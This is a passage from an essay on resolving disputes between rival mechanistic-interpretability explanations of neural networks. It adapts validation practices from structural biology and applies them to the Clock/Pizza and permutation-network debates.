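4. A third party chooses the held-out prompts, donor prompts and interventions after both teams have frozen their explanations. The teams can use this test only once.
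5. Both teams repeat their analysis on null networks and on a network with a planted circuit.
6. They repeat the comparison with every defensible choice of ablation, metric and other settings. They report the result with and without the settings that picked the wrong circuit in the planted network.
7. They release the weights, code and prompts, along with the masks, which record the components and edges that each circuit keeps.
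8. Somebody with no stake in either explanation repeats the analysis.

The sixth step uses Mahale's threshold for a narrower question, which is whether the analyses favour the same explanation. A reasonable minimum would be 80% of them, and they don't all have to produce the same circuit or statement.

Most of this requires few resources. Kleywegt, Velankar and Patwardhan cite an estimate that archiving a protein structure forever costs about 1% as much as determining it. Circuits need far less storage than microscope images. A mask for GPT-2 small needs one bit for each of 32,491 edges, or about 4 kilobytes, whereas the largest set of cryo-EM images in the public archive took up more than 12 terabytes in 2018. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some null tests need only one extra run of the network. Planting a circuit takes more work because somebody has to train or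 compile another network.

The seventh step is the hardest for commercial systems. Outsiders can't download Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they can't repeat Anthropic's analysis of how it adds. A company could run a locked test on an outsider's behalf, but everyone else would have to trust that it ran the test correctly.

The procedure can end in four ways:

| Verdict | When it applies | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
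| One preferred | It is accurate enough, beats its rival by the agreed margin, and does so in at least 80% of the analyses | That explanation, with the inputs and level of detail it covers |
| Equivalent | The two are the same explanation at the agreed level, or their circuits are interchangeable on tests that can detect a difference | One explanation |
| Tied | The claims conflict and both are accurate enough, but neither wins by the margin, or the winner depends on the analysis | Both, with a test that might separate them |
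| Both rejected | Neither is accurate enough, or both do as well on null networks | The predictions that failed |

The teams can declare a tie only if the test was large enough to rule out a lead that matters. Suppose they agreed that a lead of 10 percentage points would matter. If the measured lead is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 7, they can rule out a lead that large and declare a tie. If the interval runs from −8 to 12, they can't rule it out and need more trials.

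The wording of the claims can also change the verdict. In the small network where either A or B is enough to produce the output, "only A produces it" and "only B produces it" are both false, so the teams should reject both. If the teams instead claim "A is enough" and "B is enough", both claims are true and don't conflict.

### Two disputes as test cases

The table applies the procedure to the released "Clock" network, which learned addition modulo 59 with trained attention, and to the networks that combine permutations of five objects. Nobody registered predictions or locked a test in either dispute, so the verdicts are provisional.

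| Step | Clock against Pizza | Matrix multiplication against cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | The network adds angles, or it adds points | The neurons multiply matrices, or they detect cosets |
| Equivalent? | No. Only Pizza makes confidence depend on a − b | Not in how the neurons work, though both rank the answers in the same order |
| Prediction on which they differ | With one circle left, Pizza should fail on opposite numbers | It has to concern the neurons, since the ranking of answers can't separate the accounts |
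| Locked test | Anyone can run all 3,481 inputs, so only interventions can be held out | The same applies to all 14,400 inputs |
| Controls | On artificial logits made from one formula, the other still explained 81% of the variance | Interventions meant to support cosets had similar effects on addition modulo 53, where the coset account can't apply |
| Different analyses | The shape formed by the neurons' values favours points, but accuracy with one circle favours angles | All 100 networks had the properties that both teams reported |
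| Re-analysis | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-analysed the released network | Wu and colleagues trained new networks, but had their own account to defend |
| Verdict | Points preferred for the input to the MLP; tied for the whole algorithm | Both rejected as complete explanations |

The two claims in the Clock dispute get separate verdicts. The disc favours points as the explanation of the MLP's input, but the network's success on opposite numbers leaves the rest of the algorithm in doubt. For the network with constant attention, Pizza is clearly the preferred explanation.

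Lan and colleagues describe the two peer-reviewed accounts of permutations as partly correct but impossible to compare because of how the teams ran their experiments. The best reason for rejecting them as complete explanations is that both leave out how the neurons work together, and without that the network need not choose the right answer. The two teams' findings about individual neurons still stand. Wu and colleagues' account is preferable for the roughly half of networks where it gives a strong guarantee, but the rest still need an explanation.

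### Where the comparison with structural biology breaks down

Structural biologists developed many of their safeguards to deal with measurement noise, which a trained network doesn't have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. Half-sets and held-out prompts are therefore likely to help less than their equivalents do in structural biology. Null networks and planted circuits remain just as useful, because the errors they reveal don't come from measurement noise.

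Easy access to the network also creates a problem for registered predictions, because anyone with the weights can run the deciding experiment in private and then "predict" the result. The third party should therefore choose the interventions after the teams have frozen their explanations, though a team that has explored the network for months may still know how most interventions will turn out. The objection also doesn't change the fact that perfect measurements haven't ended these disputes. When two explanations agree on every experiment so far, repeating those experiments more precisely won't help.

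A second objection overstates the difference between crystals and networks. It holds that a crystal has one arrangement of atoms, whereas the right explanation of a network depends on the level of detail somebody chooses. But an atomic model from a crystal averages over all the molecules in it and the duration of the experiment, and a single cryo-EM experiment can reveal several shapes of the same protein, which researchers deposit as separate entries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has objective answers too, because once researchers have fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error, the best candidate depends on the network and not on anyone's preferences.

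But studying the network can't settle which level to explain. If one team wants to explain individual neurons and the other wants to explain only the answers, they can't get past the first step of the procedure. On the 2-SAT network, for example, the simpler account predicted the answers better, while the more complex one described the neurons better. A team can choose the level that suits its purpose, but two teams with different purposes may reasonably disagree about which one to use.

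Percentiles don't carry over well to circuits either. The Protein Data Bank can rank a structure against others of similar resolution because resolution is a rough common measure of how much detail the data contain, but circuits have no equivalent measure. A faithfulness of 87% could be high for one task and ablation method and low for another, so a percentile across published circuits would mix incomparable numbers. A shared archive would have to start with a few standard tasks and settings, and rank only the circuits tested on them.

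The last objection is that people will learn to game any fixed score, and structural biology offers plenty of support for it. Kleywegt and colleagues describe refinement programs that push the angles along a protein chain towards normal values, which reduces the outliers in the standard check on those angles without necessarily improving the atomic model. Another check, used for cryo-EM, counts the atoms that lie inside the map at a density level chosen by the depositor, who can raise the score by choosing a lower level. Circuit scores have the same weakness. Mahale cites earlier work showing that people can inflate sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two of the four metrics in the grid, without changing the network's predictions or the explanations.

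The workshop proposed judging a result by quantities that the program had not optimised. It recommended that refinement software record which restraints it used and that validation reports display them. Circuit researchers could do the same by stating which score their search optimised and judging the circuit by something else. The registered prediction is also harder to game than a standing benchmark, because it is specific to one dispute and the third party chooses the test late.

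This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each team can still press for a prediction it expects to win or argue that an inconvenient ablation isn't defensible. Good checks can also stop working when methods change. *Preserving Information and Integrity in Cryo-EM*, a 2025 preprint, argues that half-maps deposited under the 2022 rule can make resolution estimates too high or too low, because they don't preserve the weighting that modern software applies. Kleywegt and colleagues raise a similar concern about programs that predict protein structures. These programs were trained on the Protein Data Bank, so they may pack atoms realistically even where the structure is wrong, which would make realistic packing weaker evidence. The organisations that run the archive can respond by changing the requirements for everyone who deposits a structure. No organisation has that power over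 interpretability research, so for now two teams will follow a procedure like this one only if both agree to it, or if a journal or regulator insists.
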